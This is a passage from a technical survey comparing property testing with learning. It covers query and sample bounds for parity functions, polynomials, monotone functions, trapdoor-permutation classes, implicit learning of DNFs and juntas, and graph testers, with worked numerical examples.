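These properties are artificial, but the paper also finds a gap for halfspaces in d dimensions. Linear programming can test whether f is a halfspace in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Estimating the distance from f to the nearest halfspace, which is roughly as hard as tolerant testing, takes O(d/ε²) queries. But if a standard conjecture about finding k numbers that sum to zero is true, then for constant d no algorithm can estimate this distance in time (1/ε)^(⌈(d+1)/2⌉ − γ), for any γ > 0. In four dimensions,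 for example, the estimate would take O(1/ε²) queries but time that grows nearly as 1/ε³ or faster.

### Coin tosses

Comparing a hypothesis with an unknown function f takes on the order of 1/ε fresh examples, but comparing one with an unknown probability distribution can take exponentially many. A distribution learner receives unlabeled samples from an unknown distribution and must output a distribution close to it. Distance for both learners and testers is usually measured in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

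Goldreich and colleagues considered the class of distributions over {0,1}^n produced by n independent tosses of a single coin with any bias p from 0 to 1. A learner only has to estimate p. With n = 100 and a fair coin, a hundred samples contain 10,000 tosses, so the estimate is within 0.01 of the true bias about 95 percent of the time. The resulting distribution is then within about 0.08 of the true one. For any n, on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to get within ε, and the learner's hypothesis always belongs to the class.

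A tester needs exponentially many samples. The class contains the uniform distribution (p = 1/2). Let S be a random set containing half of all n-bit strings, and let B_S be the uniform distribution over S. B_S is at distance 1/2 from the uniform distribution, and for a typical S it is far from every other member of the class. If p is close to 0 or 1, the coin puts most of its probability on a few strings that are very unlikely under B_S. For other values of p, about half of the coin's probability falls outside S.

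A tester cannot distinguish the two cases if no string appears twice. Samples from the uniform distribution are then random distinct strings, and so are samples from B_S, because S is random. The probability of a repetition among m samples is at most about m²/2^n. For n = 100, this probability is below one in a million even after a trillion samples. The tester therefore needs on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, regardless of its running time.

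The learner needs so few samples because the tosses are promised to be independent and have the same bias, so the share of ones determines the entire distribution. For B_S, the learner would output a nearly fair coin, and a hundred more samples would give no sign of the error.

### Learning in a stricter distance

Even when the learner outputs a good hypothesis Q, checking it against the unknown distribution P can be expensive. Over N possible outcomes, telling whether P and Q are fairly close or far apart in total variation takes Ω(N/log N) samples, by a result of Gregory and Paul Valiant. For many classes this is far more than learning takes. Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath (2015), in *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions*, made the check cheaper by requiring more of the learner. They measure its error in chi-squared distance,

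χ²(P, Q) = Σ (P(i) − Q(i))²/Q(i),

where the sum runs over all outcomes i. This distance is at least four times the square of the total variation distance, and it can be much larger. Suppose Q is uniform over a million outcomes, and P is the same except that one outcome has an extra probability of 0.01. The total variation distance is only about 0.01, but the chi-squared distance is about 100.

Their tester has three steps:

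1. Learn a hypothesis Q that, if P is in the class, is close to P in chi-squared distance and close to the class in total variation.
2. Compute whether Q is close to the class, and reject if it is not. This takes no new samples.
3. Use fresh samples to distinguish χ²(P, Q) ≤ ε²/2 from a total variation distance of at least ε, after adjusting the constants.

The third step may reject some distributions P that are close to Q in total variation, such as the one with the extra 0.01. If that distribution were in the class, a successful learner would not have made such an error.

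The check estimates the chi-squared distance from the number of times X_i that each outcome appears in about m fresh samples. It adds up

((X_i − m·Q(i))² − X_i)/(m·Q(i))

over the outcomes. If the number of samples is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean m, the expected total is m·χ²(P, Q). When P = Q, each of the N terms has variance 2, so the total typically varies by about √(2N). The expected totals in the two cases differ by an amount of order mε², which exceeds this variation once m is of order √N/ε². The full tester leaves out some outcomes with very small Q(i), whose terms would be too unstable.

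One application is testing whether the probabilities of outcomes 1 to N never increase. For constant ε, learning such a distribution in chi-squared distance takes only O(log N) samples, so the check uses nearly all the samples. The tester uses O(√N/ε²) samples, which Acharya and colleagues prove is optimal up to a constant factor for large N.

A stricter learner does not make the coin-toss class easy to test. The class has N = 2^n outcomes, so even √N is exponential in n. For the related class of n independent bits with possibly different biases, Acharya and colleagues give a tester that uses O((2^(n/2) + n)/ε²) samples and prove a lower bound of Ω(2^(n/2)/ε²).

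## Properties that are far cheaper to test than to learn

The tester built from a proper learner uses nearly all of its data to find a hypothesis. For some classes, a tester can do without that data because it doesn't need a hypothesis. Goldreich and colleagues described four of the five classes below in their 1998 paper. Researchers have studied the fifth, the monotone functions, for more than two decades.

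### Functions with half of their values fixed

One example is the class of all functions f over {0,1}^n with f(x) = 1 whenever x1 = 1 and no restriction when x1 = 0. The tester draws random examples and rejects if it finds one with x1 = 1 and f(x) = 0. The distance from f to the class is the probability of drawing such an example, because changing those values to 1 turns f into a member. If f is 0.1-far from the class, the probability that 11 examples all miss a violation is at most 0.9^11, or about 31 percent. In general, O(1/ε) examples are enough for every n and every distribution.

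A learner must also determine the values on inputs with x1 = 0, which can be labelled in any way, so the VC dimension is 2^(n−1) and distribution-free learning takes Ω(2^n) examples. Queries and a uniform distribution hardly help, because the learner must guess every value it has not observed, and for a random function in the class half of those guesses are wrong on average. With n = 50 and ε = 0.1, it must observe about 60 percent of the 2^49 values on inputs with x1 = 0, or roughly 3·10^14.

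This gap is uninteresting because the class constrains only half of the function. Every function in the class must equal 1 on that half, which is easy to test, but it can take any values on the other half, which the tester can ignore and the learner has to learn. One could produce the same gap from any easily testable class by adding enough inputs on which the function is unconstrained.

### Parity functions

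Parity functions are another name for the linear functions mentioned earlier. Write f_S for the one that adds up the bits in the set S of positions. Every parity function satisfies

f(x) + f(y) = f(x ⊕ y) modulo 2,

where x ⊕ y is the bit-by-bit sum of x and y modulo 2. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test picks x and y uniformly at random, queries f at x, y and x ⊕ y, and rejects if the equation fails. A parity function always passes. Mihir Bellare and others proved in 1995 that a function at distance d from the parity functions fails with probability at least d.

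The proof uses Fourier analysis. For each set S, let c_S be the share of inputs on which f agrees with f_S, minus the share on which they differ. Then c_S = 1 − 2·dist(f, f_S), so no c_S is larger than 1 − 2d. The squares of all the c_S add up to 1, and their cubes add up to Pr[pass] − Pr[fail]. Therefore

1 − 2·Pr[fail] = Σ c_S³ ≤ (1 − 2d)·Σ c_S² = 1 − 2d,

which gives Pr[fail] ≥ d. For the function "x1 and x2", the nearest parity functions are at distance 1/4. Three of the c_S are 1/2, one is −1/2, and the rest are 0. The cubes add up to 1/4, so the function fails the test with probability 3/8.

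With ε = 0.1 and error probability 1/3, the tester needs 11 rounds, since 0.9^11 is below 1/3 and 0.9^10 is not. At three queries per round, it makes 33 queries regardless of n.

For n = 1,000, a learner needs 1,000 queries. It can find S by querying each input that contains a single 1, because the value there shows whether that position is in S. Fewer queries are not enough, because each answer gives only one linear equation for the 1,000 unknown bits that describe S. After 999 answers, at least two parity functions still fit. They differ on half of all inputs, so no hypothesis can be within 0.1 of both.

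The tester has this advantage only with queries, since testing parity functions from random examples takes about as many examples as learning them.

### Polynomials of high degree

Goldreich and colleagues found a much larger gap for polynomials in n variables of total degree at most n, computed modulo a prime q between n^4 and 2n^4. Rubinfeld and Sudan's test picks a random point x and a random direction h, and queries f at the n + 2 points x, x + h, ..., x + (n+1)h. Along this line, a member of the class is a polynomial of degree at most n in one variable, so it satisfies

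Σ (−1)^i · C(n+1, i) · f(x + ih) = 0,

where i runs from 0 to n + 1. For polynomials of degree 1, this means that the value at the middle of three evenly spaced points is the average of the other two.

On the order of n³ + n/ε queries are enough to test the class. (Goldreich and colleagues give the smaller of these two terms, but this must be a slip, because for very small ε every tester needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries.)

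A learner must determine all C(2n, n) coefficients, and each query gives one linear equation for them. With fewer queries than coefficients, at least q polynomials fit all the answers, and any two of them agree on less than 1/n³ of the inputs, so the learner succeeds with probability at most 1/q. For n = 50 and ε = 0.1, testing takes on the order of 10^5 queries, while learning takes about 10^29.

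### Monotone functions

The earliest tester for monotone functions picks a random edge of the cube (two inputs that differ in one bit) and checks that the function's value does not drop from 1 to 0 when that bit changes from 0 to 1. It needs O(n/ε) queries. According to *A o(n) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions over the Hypercube* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2013), this bound is tight for the edge test, so using fewer queries requires a different test.

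The function that negates x1 shows the weakness of the edge test. It is at distance 1/2 from monotone, the largest distance possible, but only the edges where x1 changes violate monotonicity, and these are one edge in n. A test that changes about √n zeros to ones in a single step includes x1 with probability about 1/√n. Changing many more bits would not work for every function, because most inputs have between n/2 − √n and n/2 + √n ones, and a function can be far from monotone even if all its violations are among these inputs.

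*On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015) gives a tester that compares such pairs of inputs and makes Õ(√n/ε²) queries. It chooses all its queries in advance and always accepts monotone functions. Oded Goldreich, commenting on the paper, describes the main result as a pair test that rejects functions ε-far from monotone with probability at least ε²/√n.

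In *Testable Testing*, Chen and colleagues cite a nearly matching lower bound from 2026, which first appeared in a 2025 preprint by Chen, Chen and colleagues, *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries*. For every constant c > 0, there is a distance ε_c at which testing takes Ω(n^(1/2−c)) queries, even if the tester has two-sided error and adapts its queries to earlier answers. If the tester can adapt only a constant number of times, the bound is √n up to logarithmic factors.

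An earlier and simpler construction explains where √n comes from. It draws 2^√n random terms, each an AND of √n variables. For each term, the inputs that satisfy it and no other term form a region with its own secret variable. In half of the test cases, f equals the secret variable on each region and is monotone, while in the other half f equals its negation and is usually far from monotone. To tell the cases apart, a tester must query two inputs in the same region that differ in the secret variable. Changing many bits at once would make such a difference more likely, but changing many more than √n ones to zeros would make the term false, and changing many more than √n zeros to ones would lead to inputs with unusually many ones, where f is always 1. So each query seems to test only about √n of the n possible secret variables, which suggests that the tester needs about √n queries.

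But a tester can do better against this construction. It first uses q queries to find about q√n variables that do not appear in the term. It can change these from 1 to 0 without leaving the region, which compensates for changing an equal number of zeros to ones. Each further query can therefore test about q√n variables, so n^(1/4) queries are enough. A 2017 construction with nested regions raised the lower bound to about n^(1/3). Chen and colleagues use many levels of regions to reach n^(1/2−c).

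In their theorem, the distance ε_c shrinks rapidly as c approaches 0, so a tester with n^0.49 queries might still have existed for a fixed distance such as 0.001. Minzer (2025), in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*, ruled this out for some constant distance by combining many copies of f. The new function computes f on k separate blocks of input, divides the results into groups, and equals 1 if some group is all ones. If f is monotone, so is the new function. If f is ε-far from monotone, each group is large enough to contain, with high probability, a block x with f(x) = 1 that lies below a partner with value 0. When only one group is all ones, replacing such an x in that group with its partner changes the combined value from 1 to 0. The new function is therefore at least a constant distance from monotone, and Minzer obtains a lower bound of n^(1/2−o(1)) queries, where o(1)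 goes to 0 as n grows.

Learning monotone functions takes a number of queries exponential in √n. *Learning circuits with few negations* (Blais, Canonne and colleagues, 2014) proves a lower bound of 2^(Ω(√n/ε)) queries for ε between n^(−1/6) and a constant below 1/2. Avrim Blum, Carl Burch and John Langford had already shown that learning to any constant error below 1/2 requires 2^(Ω(√n)) queries. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, testing takes about 100 queries, while learning takes 2^100, or about 10^30.

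The best known learner, by Nader Bshouty and Christino Tamon, comes close to this bound. It estimates the numbers c_S from the linearity proof for all sets S of at most √n/ε positions. On average over inputs, at most √n single-bit changes alter a monotone function's value. The squares of c_S over all larger sets therefore add up to at most ε, so the learner can ignore those sets. It computes the remaining n^(O(√n/ε)) estimates from random examples, and they give a good approximation of f.

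### Values that are easy to check and hard to compute

In the last of the five classes, the gap is in computing time. The class uses one-way permutations, which are rearrangements of the n-bit strings that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A trapdoor permutation is a one-way permutation that also has a small circuit for reversing it, though the circuit is hard to find. The RSA cryptosystem uses a candidate for such a permutation, which takes y to the remainder of y^e on division by N. For N = 33 and e = 3, the number 8 goes to 17, because 8³ = 512 = 15·33 + 17. It is easy to check in this way that 8 is a cube root of 17 modulo 33, but when N has hundreds of digits, no known method finds such roots quickly without the factors of N.

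Goldreich and colleagues take a family with one permutation p_a for each n-bit string a, and define

f_a(x) = (a, p_a^(−1)(x)).

The value of f_a at x consists of the name a and the string y for which p_a(y) = x. The trapdoor lets a small circuit compute f_a.

The tester draws random examples, each consisting of an input x and a value (a, y). It rejects if p_a(y) ≠ x in any example, or if two examples have different names. Members always pass. For an ε-far function f, there are two cases:

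- Some name a appears with probability at least 1 − ε/2. Since f differs from f_a with probability above ε, more than an ε/2 share of examples have the name a and a wrong y. The probability that m examples contain none of these is below (1 − ε/2)^m.
- Every name appears with probability below 1 − ε/2. All m examples then have the same name with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^(m−1).

For ε = 0.1 and error probability 1/3, 23 examples are enough, under any distribution.

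A fast learner, by contrast, would break the permutation, even if it only worked under the uniform distribution. To find p_a^(−1)(x), one could choose random strings y_i and compute x_i = p_a(y_i). Each x_i is then uniformly random, and (x_i, (a, y_i)) is a correct example of f_a. One could train the learner on these examples and apply its hypothesis to x. The answer would be right with probability at least 1 − δ − ε, where δ is the learner's error probability. If the permutations are one-way, no such learner exists.

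A learner with unlimited time would need only one example, because the example contains the name a, which determines p_a and therefore its inverse. Learning a parity function, by contrast, takes n queries but very little computation.

Each value y of f_a is a long string, and the tester needs all of y to check it. In 1998 Goldreich and colleagues left open whether some class of Boolean functions has a similar gap. With Boolean functions, a tester with queries could collect y one bit at a time, but then a learner should be allowed queries too. The hardness proof does not cover such a learner, because answering its queries would already require inverting p_a.

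### The five classes compared

The table gives the number of values each task needs for a constant error probability. For the trapdoor class, it also gives the running time.

| Class | Testing | Learning | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 on half the inputs, free on the rest | O(1/ε) | Ω(2^n) | Random examples, any distribution |
| Parity functions | O(1/ε) | n | Queries, uniform distribution |
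| Polynomials of degree n in n variables over a large field | O(n³ + n/ε) | C(2n, n), which is at least 2^n | Queries, uniform distribution |
| Monotone functions | Õ(√n/ε²); at least n^(1/2−o(1)) for some constant ε | 2^(Ω(√n/ε)) | Queries, uniform distribution |
| Functions f_a from trapdoor permutations | O(1/ε), in polynomial time | One example, but not in polynomial time if the permutations are one-way | Random examples; any distribution for testing, uniform for learning |

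### What a tester knows when it accepts

Ron remarks in a footnote to *Property Testing* that one could call testing a form of learning, since the tester learns whether the function has the property. Counting bits is one way to measure how much else the tester learns.

A tester that makes q queries to a Boolean function receives q bits. Suppose a class contains M functions, any two of which are more than 2ε apart. No hypothesis is within ε of two of them, so a learner must in effect name the right one, which takes log2 M bits. More precisely, once we fix the learner's random choices, it can output at most 2^q different hypotheses. To succeed with probability 2/3 on every function, it needs 2^q ≥ 2M/3, or

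q ≥ log2 M − 0.6.

There are 2^1000 parity functions over 1,000 variables, each at distance 1/2 from all the others, so a learner needs 1,000 bits. The tester receives 33 bits, three in each of 11 rounds. These give only 22 bits of information about which parity function it is, because the first two answers in a passing round determine the third. The 22 random inputs x and y are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case exactly 2^978 parity functions agree with all 33 answers.

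The tester also cannot predict the function at a new input. The 22 answers determine a parity function only on sums of the inputs x and y, which make up 2^22 of the 2^1000 inputs. At every other input, half of the parity functions that fit the answers have the value 0 and half have the value 1. A user who sees only that the test accepted f learns that f is probably close to some parity function, but learns nothing about which one, because the test accepts every parity function with certainty.

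Acceptance can reveal more for other classes. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two sides with no edge inside either side. Goldreich and colleagues test this by checking whether pairs of vertices share an edge, and the number of checks depends only on ε. The tester picks a small random sample of vertices and looks for a suitable split of the sample. This split extends to the whole graph because each vertex with a neighbour on one side of the sample can be placed on the other side. Ron points out that after the tester accepts, one can find any vertex's side in time polynomial in 1/ε, and that if the graph is bipartite, the resulting split leaves few edges inside either side.

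The test still reveals very little about which edges the graph has. If the two sides have N/2 vertices each, any of the N²/4 pairs between them may or may not be an edge. As with the functions that are free on half of their inputs, a learner with ε = 0.1 must examine about 60 percent of these pairs. The gap between testing and learning is more interesting here, though, because the free pairs are not specified in advance, so the tester has to determine whether any suitable split exists.

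The trapdoor class is an extreme case of a tester identifying its function. The first example contains the function's name a, so a tester that accepts a member has identified it exactly, but still cannot compute the function's value at a new input. Counting bits gives a lower bound on the data a learner needs, but does not bound the time it needs to process that data.

### Where the cheap tests come from

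All of these tests check small constraints that every member of the class satisfies. The constraint is an equation between three values for parity functions, an equation between n + 2 values on a line for polynomials, and the order of two values for monotone functions. In the trapdoor class, the tester checks each example separately and compares the names. For a bipartite graph, the constraint is that a small part of the graph must also be bipartite.

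Suppose that each constraint involves k inputs, and that the tester can pick constraints at random so that every ε-far function violates the chosen one with probability at least ρ. After (ln 3)/ρ rounds, the probability of missing every violation is at most 1/3. The tester therefore needs about

1.1·k/ρ

queries. The number of functions in the class does not appear in this formula, while a learner must receive at least enough information to tell them apart. For parity functions, k is 3 and ρ is at least ε, so n does not appear either. For monotone functions, k is 2 and ρ is about ε²/√n.

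Constraints that all members satisfy are usually easy to find, but it is difficult to prove that a function far from the property violates many of them. For monotone functions, part of this proof is a result that Minzer attributes to Eldar Fischer and others. Call two inputs a violating pair if one lies below the other but has the larger value. If f is at distance ε from monotone, one can find exactly ε·2^n violating pairs that share no inputs. There cannot be more such disjoint pairs, because a monotone function must differ from f on at least one input of each pair.

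This result does not yet give a fast test, because a tester also has to find violating pairs. The number of queries this takes depends on how the tester chooses pairs, as well as on how many pairs violate the property. The probability that one of two random inputs lies below the other is less than 2·(3/4)^n, so choosing pairs at random would take exponentially many queries. Choosing only pairs one bit apart takes about n queries for some functions, and choosing pairs up to about √n bits apart takes about √n.

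Knowing the distribution matters for the same reason. If all the probability is on a few inputs, a function can be far from monotone because of its values there, even though nearly all the pairs the tester would choose are in order. This is why distribution-free testing of monotone functions takes so many more queries.

Some classes have no constraints that involve only a few inputs. Goldreich and colleagues pick 2^(N/10) functions over {0,1}^n at random, where N = 2^n is the number of inputs. Almost every function is 1/4-far from this class. But a tester that queries only N/20 inputs cannot reliably distinguish a random member of the class from a random function, because their values on those inputs are distributed almost identically. The tester must therefore query a constant fraction of all inputs. A learner can query all N, so testing this class reduces the number of queries by at most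 a constant factor.

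## Testing by implicit learning

Parity functions and low-degree polynomials can be tested with few queries because their values satisfy equations that involve only a few inputs. The s-term DNFs have no obvious equation of this kind. A tester that runs a proper learner for them needs more queries as n grows, because the learner has to identify the variables in its hypothesis. This holds even for the n functions that each copy one input bit. Any two differ on half of all inputs, so by the counting bound used for parity functions, a learner needs at least log2 n − 0.6 queries to tell them apart. Servedio (2010), in *Testing by implicit learning*, notes that proper learners for virtually every interesting class need Ω(log n) queries.

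A tester can check whether f copies a single bit without finding out which one. In 2002, Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky showed how to test single literals and conjunctions with O(1/ε) queries, and s-term DNFs without negations with Õ(s²/ε) queries. They asked whether something similar was possible for all s-term DNFs. In 2007, Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues answered yes in *Testing for Concise Representations*, with a general method that also works for decision trees, circuits and several other classes. Their tester learns a formula over a few variables without identifying those variables, and its number of queries doesn't depend on n. Distances are measured under the uniform distribution.

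### Replacing a formula by a shorter one

The method relies on every member of the class being close to another member that depends on few variables. In a DNF with s = 10 terms, for example, a term with ten or more literals is true on at most one input in 1,024, so dropping all such terms changes the function on at most 10/1,024 of inputs, just under 1 percent. The remaining terms have at most nine literals each, so they contain at most 90 variables, regardless of n. The shorter formula is still a DNF with at most ten terms, so it belongs to the same class.

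For general s and any permitted error τ, one can drop the terms with more than log2(s/τ) literals. Each dropped term is true on less than a τ/s fraction of inputs, so dropping them all changes the function on at most a τ fraction. The remaining terms contain at most s·log2(s/τ) variables.

An error of 1 percent is too large for the actual algorithm. Let f' be the shorter formula. The tester can only query f, but it will look for a short formula that fits all its examples. There are at most 181^90 ten-term DNFs with at most nine literals per term over 90 variables. By the calculation used earlier for conjunctions, ruling out all the far ones at ε = 0.1 takes

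(90·ln 181 + ln 3)/0.1 ≈ 4,690

examples. If f and f' differ on 10/1,024 of inputs, about 46 of these examples have labels that contradict f'. The tester may then find no formula that fits and reject f, although f is in the class. It also makes many other queries while preparing the examples, so τ has to be far below one divided by the total number of queries.

The number of variables grows only with log(1/τ), so a smaller τ adds relatively few. Dropping only the terms with 50 or more literals changes f on at most 10/2^50 of inputs, which is less than one in 10^14, and leaves at most 490 variables. Even a trillion queries, each uniformly random, would then have less than a 1 percent chance of including an input where f and f' differ.

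More variables also mean more queries, which require a smaller τ. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a small enough τ exists when the number of variables grows like log(1/τ), but not when it grows like 1/√τ. Some classes have no such approximation. For example, the parity of all n bits differs on exactly half of the inputs from any function that ignores one of the bits, because flipping that bit changes the parity but not the other function.

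A decision tree with s leaves doesn't need the approximation, because it has s − 1 nodes that read a bit and so is an (s−1)-junta. A decision list, which checks literals in a fixed order and outputs the value attached to the first true one, can involve all n variables. But each check determines the output for half of the remaining inputs, so cutting the list off after log2(1/τ) checks changes it on at most a τ fraction of inputs.

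### Finding the blocks that matter

The tester randomly assigns each of the n variables to one of r blocks. If f depends on k variables, a given pair of them lands in the same block with probability 1/r, so the probability that at least one pair does is at most C(k,2)/r. For k = 90 and r = 2k² = 16,200, this bound is 4,005/16,200, or about 25 percent, and using more blocks reduces it. The number of blocks depends on k but not on n.

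The tester uses the independence test from a 2004 paper on juntas by Fischer and others to check whether f depends on any variable in a block. The test picks random values for all variables outside the block, picks two random settings of the variables inside it, and compares the two values of f. If they differ, f depends on a variable in the block. If f is "x1 and x2" and the block contains x1 but not x2, the values differ with probability 1/4, because x2 must be 1 and the two settings must give x1 different values.

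Checking thousands of blocks one at a time would waste queries when at most 90 of them matter. Diakonikolas and colleagues check random unions of blocks and clear every block in a union that never changes f. Bshouty (2019), in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations*, uses binary search. Suppose the tester has found two inputs u and v with f(u) ≠ f(v). It then proceeds as follows:

1. Take half of the blocks in which u and v differ, and change them in u to their values in v. Call the new input w and query f(w).
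2. Since f(u) and f(v) differ, f(w) differs from one of them. Keep w and that input, which differ in only half as many blocks.
3. Repeat until the two inputs differ in a single block, which must then contain a relevant variable.

With 16,200 blocks, the search takes at most 14 queries. To find another block, the tester draws pairs of random inputs that agree on all the blocks found so far, until f takes different values on the two inputs in a pair. It rejects if it finds more blocks than the maximum number of relevant variables for a function in the class.

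This search is already a tester for k-juntas. Each block it finds contains at least one relevant variable, and the blocks don't overlap, so f is not a k-junta if the search finds k + 1 of them. The tester rejects only in that case, so its error is one-sided. If it stops finding new blocks before then, it accepts. Eric Blais proved in 2009 that O(k/ε + k·log k) queries are enough. The first term covers finding the pairs of inputs with different values, which takes about 1/ε queries per pair, and the second covers the binary searches.

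For constant ε, no tester can do better by more than a constant factor, so testing k-juntas takes Θ(k·log k) queries. Sağlam (2018) proved in *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* that testing whether f is a parity of exactly k variables takes Ω(k·log k) queries. The bound carries over to juntas because a parity of more than k variables is at distance 1/2 from every k-junta, so junta testers for k and k − 1 could together determine whether a parity function has exactly k variables.

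Binary search requires a tester that adapts its queries to earlier answers. A tester that chooses all its queries in advance needs on the order of k^(3/2) queries, up to logarithmic factors, and a tester that receives only random examples cannot run the search.

For k = 20, k·log2 k is about 86, while a learner has about a million table rows to determine. The junta tester roughly locates the relevant variables but reveals almost nothing about how f depends on them.

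### Examples over hidden variables

To test for DNFs or decision trees, the tester also has to find out how f depends on the relevant variables. For this it needs labelled examples that consist of k bits, one for each hidden variable, and a value of f. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct them from random n-bit inputs. The tester draws a random input z and queries f(z). It then splits the variables in each block it has found into those that are 0 in z and those that are 1, and applies the independence test several times to each part. The part that affects f contains the hidden variable, so the tester learns that variable's value in z.

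Suppose a block consists of x3, x17, x40 and x92, to which z gives the values 0, 1, 1 and 0. If changing x3 and x92 sometimes changes f while changing x17 and x40 never does, then the hidden variable is 0 in z. The tester gets this value without having to identify whether the variable is x3 or x92. If changing either pair can change f, the block contains at least two relevant variables, so the tester rejects.

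After collecting enough examples, the tester checks every member of the class over k variables against them, without making any queries. It accepts if at least one member fits every example and rejects otherwise.

A member f of the class passes because f' fits the examples, provided that no two variables of f' share a block and no query hits an input where f and f' differ. Now suppose f is ε-far from the class. If f is also far from every junta of the permitted size, the tester finds too many blocks and rejects. Otherwise, f is close to a junta over the blocks found, and the labels match this junta. Any member of the class that fits enough random examples is probably close to the junta, and therefore to f. Since no member is close to f, probably none fits the examples, and the tester rejects. The argument requires the class to stay the same when its variables are renamed. Without this property,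 a formula that fits the hidden variables might not belong to the class when written with their real names.

### From s⁴/ε² to s/ε

Let k be the number of hidden variables and M the number of candidate formulas over them. The 2007 method makes Õ(k²·(ln M)²/ε²) queries. For s-term DNFs, k and ln M are both about s, up to logarithmic factors, so it makes Õ(s⁴/ε²) queries. Others later reduced this to about s/ε², and Bshouty then reduced it to Õ(s/ε).

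| Class | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Bshouty |
|---|---|---|
| DNFs with s terms | Õ(s⁴/ε²) | Õ(s/ε) |
| Decision trees of size s | Õ(s⁴/ε²) | Õ(s/ε) |
| Decision lists | Õ(1/ε²) | Õ(1/ε) |
| Boolean circuits of size s | Õ(s⁶/ε²) | Õ(s²/ε) |

Bshouty reduces the number of queries partly by constructing examples differently. The 2007 method runs independence tests on every block for every example, whereas Bshouty gives all variables in a block the same random bit. If the block contains only one relevant variable, that variable gets a known random value, so each example requires only one query.

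The shortcut can hide violations. Suppose f is the sum of x1, x2 and x3 modulo 2, and all three are in one block. If they always have the same value, f equals that value and looks like a single variable. The tester therefore first checks that f behaves nearly like a single literal on each block when the variables outside the block have suitable fixed values. It also reads the hidden variables on O(1/ε) ordinary random inputs and checks that f would have the same value if every variable in each block were set to the value of that block's hidden variable.

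The tester also needs fewer examples if it has fewer candidates to consider. There are 2^(Õ(s²)) DNFs with s terms over about s variables, because a term can contain any number of literals. Bshouty shows that with high probability none of the tester's random inputs satisfies a long term, so the tester only has to consider formulas with short terms. There are 2^(Õ(s)) of these, which reduces the number of examples from Õ(s²/ε) to Õ(s/ε). Under an unknown distribution, the tester can't choose the hidden values and must read them for each example, and it then needs Õ(s²/ε) queries for decision trees.

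According to Bshouty, Sağlam's result implies that the bounds for DNFs and decision trees under the uniform distribution are optimal up to logarithmic factors. In 2007 the best known lower bound for adaptive testers of these classes was only about log s.

Compared with learning, the gain is smaller than the phrase "independent of n" suggests. By the calculation above, a learner that looks for the ten-term formula among a million named variables needs

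(90·ln 2,000,001 + ln 3)/0.1 ≈ 13,069

examples, while 90 hidden variables require 4,690. Both figures ignore the error of the approximation. Hiding the variables thus saves less than a factor of three here, and the 2007 bound of s⁴/ε² is a million even without its logarithmic factors. The saving over a learner with unlimited computing time grows only like log n. This is tiny compared with the exponential gaps for polynomials and monotone functions.

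### The form without the location

*DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) describes implicit learning as learning "up to the names of the relevant variables." When the tester accepts, it has a formula such as "(y1 and y2) or (y3 and not y4)", and f is probably close to this formula for some assignment of real variables to y1, y2, y3 and y4. The formula gives the form of f, including how many short terms are enough to describe it, and the approximate share of inputs on which f is 1. But it can't be used to predict f at a new input x without knowing which bits of x to substitute for y1, y2, y3 and y4.

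The tester identifies the block containing each hidden variable. With a million variables and 16,200 blocks, this leaves about 62 candidates for each one. Each example built by the 2007 method roughly halves the candidates, because a random input splits the block into two parts of about equal size and the example shows which part contains the hidden variable. Ten examples are usually enough to reduce 62 candidates to one. The algorithm never uses this information, but anyone who kept a record of its queries could identify the hidden variables.

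The locations of the k relevant variables remain unknown only when n is large enough. Identifying k of n variables takes at least k·log2(n/k) bits, while a tester that makes q queries receives q bits. Since q doesn't depend on n, the answers can't determine the locations once n is very large. In Bshouty's version, an example that gives every variable in a block the same value provides no information about which of them is relevant.

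*Testing Fourier Dimensionality and Sparsity* (Gopalan, O'Donnell and others, 2009) extends implicit learning from single input bits to parities of those bits. As Servedio describes it, the tester handles functions that depend only on k parities of the n input bits. It reads the values of the k relevant parities without finding out which of the 2^n possible parities they are. It uses 2^(O(k))·poly(1/ε) queries, where poly(1/ε) is some power of 1/ε, which is enough to fill in the function's entire table over the k hidden parities.

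### Faster learning requires simulated queries

The method uses few queries and its running time is only linear in n, but the running time is exponential in s because the method goes through all the candidate formulas. A fast proper learner could replace this search, but Servedio knew of none that runs in polynomial time for s-term DNFs or decision trees, even when the learner can make queries.

Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie had such a learner for s-sparse polynomials modulo 2, but it uses queries. Several of the 2007 authors built it into a tester in 2008, after solving a problem that the queries caused. The values of f can serve as labels for the approximation f' when examples are random, because random examples almost never hit an input where f and f' differ. A learner that chooses its own queries might concentrate on those inputs.

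They therefore replaced f' by a function that the tester can query without error. To obtain this function from f, the tester sets all variables in blocks with little influence to 0. If f is an s-sparse polynomial, the new function is too, and it is probably close to f. Each query to the new function takes one query to f, once the tester has found an n-bit input with the desired values of the hidden variables. The number of queries and the running time, apart from the time to write down n-bit inputs, are both polynomial in s and 1/ε.

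### Graph testers that place every vertex

The bipartiteness tester described earlier is one of several graph testers from 1998 that yield a rule for placing every vertex. Another, also by Goldreich and colleagues, tests whether a graph with N vertices has a large cut, a division of the vertices into two sides with at least ρN² edges between them. In outline, the tester works like this:

1. Pick a random sample of vertices, whose size depends on ε but not on N, and go through every way of dividing the sample into two sides.
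2. For each division, use a rule to place any other vertex: count its neighbours on each side of the sample and put it on the side with fewer.
3. Pick random pairs of vertices, apply the rule to both, and estimate how many edges run between the two sides. Accept if some division gives nearly ρN² such edges.

One of the divisions of the sample agrees with the largest cut of the whole graph. For that division, the sample shows which side has most of a vertex's neighbours, unless the numbers on the two sides are nearly equal, in which case placing the vertex wrongly loses few edges. The full algorithm places the vertices in about 1/ε batches and uses a new sample for each, because moving all vertices at once could move the neighbours the rule relied on. The number of queries is polynomial in 1/ε, but the running time is exponential because there are many possible divisions.

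Once the tester accepts, one can find which side of the division any vertex is on by checking whether it has edges to the sampled vertices, so writing out the whole division takes time linear in N. Placing a new vertex still requires access to the graph, because the rule depends on that vertex's neighbours.

### A procedure in place of a hypothesis

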